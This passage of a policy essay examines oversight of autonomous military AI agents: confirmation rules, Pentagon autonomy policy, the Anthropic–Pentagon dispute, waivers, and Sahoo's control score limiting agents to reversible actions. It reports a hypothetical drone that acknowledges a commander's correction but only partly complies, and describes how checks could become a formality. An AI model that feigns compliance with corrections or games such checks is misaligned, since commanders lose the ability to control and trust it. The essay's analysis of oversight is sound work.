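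The update may also need a wider scope. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people still read the directive as covering only the drone or munition, when it should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing definitions. Read narrowly, the directive would cover an autonomous missile fired at the vehicle in the table, but perhaps not the agent that ordered the attack. Neither the narrow nor the wider scope would cover drone resupply or changes to a force's own network.

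A US doctrine publication on targeting, revised in April, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The publication calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. "Monitoring" could mean watching the target or checking receipts on a screen, and only watching the target would meet the draft rule.

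The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Under such a treaty, an autonomous weapon that attacked tanks might remain legal while one that attacked soldiers would not, even if a drone could confirm both results equally well. Confirmation could still support the ban on unpredictable weapons, because a record of what a weapon did in the field is good evidence of whether it behaves as its makers predicted.

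Anews reports that the UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument within two years, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, and that the consensus rule lets a single country block a decision. A single country could therefore also block a requirement for confirmed effects.

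### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to the weapons use because it considered current frontier models too unreliable, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Neither the Pentagon's terms nor Anthropic's weapons exception depends on whether anyone can confirm an attack's effect.

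In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. A California judge found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A divided appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September, and Anthropic has challenged that ruling (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 13 November 2026).

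The appeals court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). This is a practical reason to put a confirmation rule in the military's own software, where commanders know its limits in advance and can waive them. But the military could also drop the rule whenever it became inconvenient. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court that its ruling could discourage AI developers from setting their own safeguards.

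### Only reversible actions when control weakens

In March 2026, Sahoo proposed rules for what an agent may do when people begin to lose control of it. Software would calculate a control score between 0 and 1 by taking the lowest of six measures, which include how strongly the agent responds to corrections and how long ago it last checked in. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agent may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it may take no autonomous action.

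In Sahoo's example, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing, and an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target. The commander tells them to ignore it. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the target area. The score falls to 0.58, which limits all eight drones to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs, and the score returns to the normal range 17 minutes after the correction.

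The proposal is untested. The drones and their scores are invented, and Sahoo says the six measures still need to be calibrated with data. The thresholds also interact in ways a commander might not expect. One measure is the unused share of the irreversibility budget, so an armed drone with a budget of five that spent one point per strike would lose permission to strike after its third strike at the latest, even though the budget alone would allow five.

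The score can also stay high when nobody knows what happened on the ground. One measure compares the agent's confidence in key assessments with the operator's. If both believe a bomb worked because they read the same release log, they agree completely, so this measure shows no problem. A missing confirmation should therefore lower the score too.

Sahoo warns that an enemy could push the score down to make agents restrict themselves. The draft rule has the same weakness, because an enemy who jams the platoon's radio stops the confirmations and, soon after, the deliveries. Headquarters can reduce the harm by having an officer ready to take over the deliveries.

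### Who pays for the sensors

The people who benefit from an agent may not be the ones who check its work. Suppose an agent handles 720 deliveries a day and saves staff officers four minutes on each, or 48 hours in total. If a soldier spends two minutes checking each delivery, the platoons lose 24 hours. The force saves time overall, but the savings go to the headquarters while tired soldiers do the extra work, so the soldiers have a reason to skip the checks.

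Budgets can create the same problem. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that in September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a small Pentagon office to recommend how the armed forces should invest in autonomy, and that the services appear set to keep most of the money for purchases. The Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous fires and watercraft resupply by fiscal year 2028. If the Army buys the weapon and another service owns the drones that could confirm its effects, each may expect the other to pay for the confirmation. The Pentagon office could recommend that no programme receive money for autonomy until it has budgeted for separate sensors and analysts.

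The Pentagon could afford a lot of confirmation. CSIS puts the 2027 budget request for its autonomous warfare group at roughly $54 billion. One percent of that would buy about 154,000 emergency satellite pictures at $3,500 each, or 420 a day. Settling who pays would be easier before a planned Autonomous Warfare Command takes shape. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that this planning was under way.

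### Who may waive the rule

Commanders will sometimes have good reason to waive the confirmation rule, for example when a surrounded unit needs ammunition and jamming blocks every confirmation. NSPM-11 offers a model, although it deals with contracts. Agency heads may exempt a company from contract termination for at most a year, and must personally report each exemption in writing within 30 days. An agent that acts every two minutes would take 21,600 actions in those 30 days, so a waiver should last only hours and go to an outside reviewer the next day.

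A superior should grant the waiver, not the officer who wants faster results, and each waiver should cover one task. A local commander who can't reach a superior should be able to grant one only to protect the unit. A person should write the reason, because an agent can produce a fluent justification for anything in seconds. No waiver should allow a strike without approval, since losing a sensor doesn't make the target record more reliable.

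Waivers can also become too easy to get if only refusals require paperwork. A September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay and requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is sensible when a refusal would leave a base without defences. If the same procedure applied to AI autonomy, a busy officer would find it easier to approve a waiver than to refuse one. The draft rule should therefore require a signed reason for approvals as well as refusals.

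### How the rule could become a formality

US targeting doctrine already includes target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used it before the strikes on Iran. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that by 2017 he could barely find people for targeting jobs. Making vetting mandatory would not help much if there were too few people to do it.

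Staff could also comply with the draft rule without confirming anything useful. They could define the effect as "weapon released", assign confirmation to a drone that is always busy elsewhere, or set the cap so high that the agent never reaches it. Someone outside the unit should therefore read a random sample of permissions and compare them with what happened.

The pattern of findings can show whether a unit is checking the effects of its actions. If 80 percent of actions succeed, checking 100 of them with the sensor from the earlier example should produce about 22 negative findings. A unit that reports none is almost certainly not checking properly.

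Headquarters can test this by planting failures. On quiet days, supply staff could put the wrong item in ten boxes and see whether the platoons report it. If soldiers confirm 30 percent of boxes without looking, there is a 97 percent chance that they will wrongly confirm at least one of the ten. Sahoo proposes testing agents in a similar way, by sending them small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands. If a planted failure is reported as a success, the agent should lose its permission for that task until the commander finds out why.
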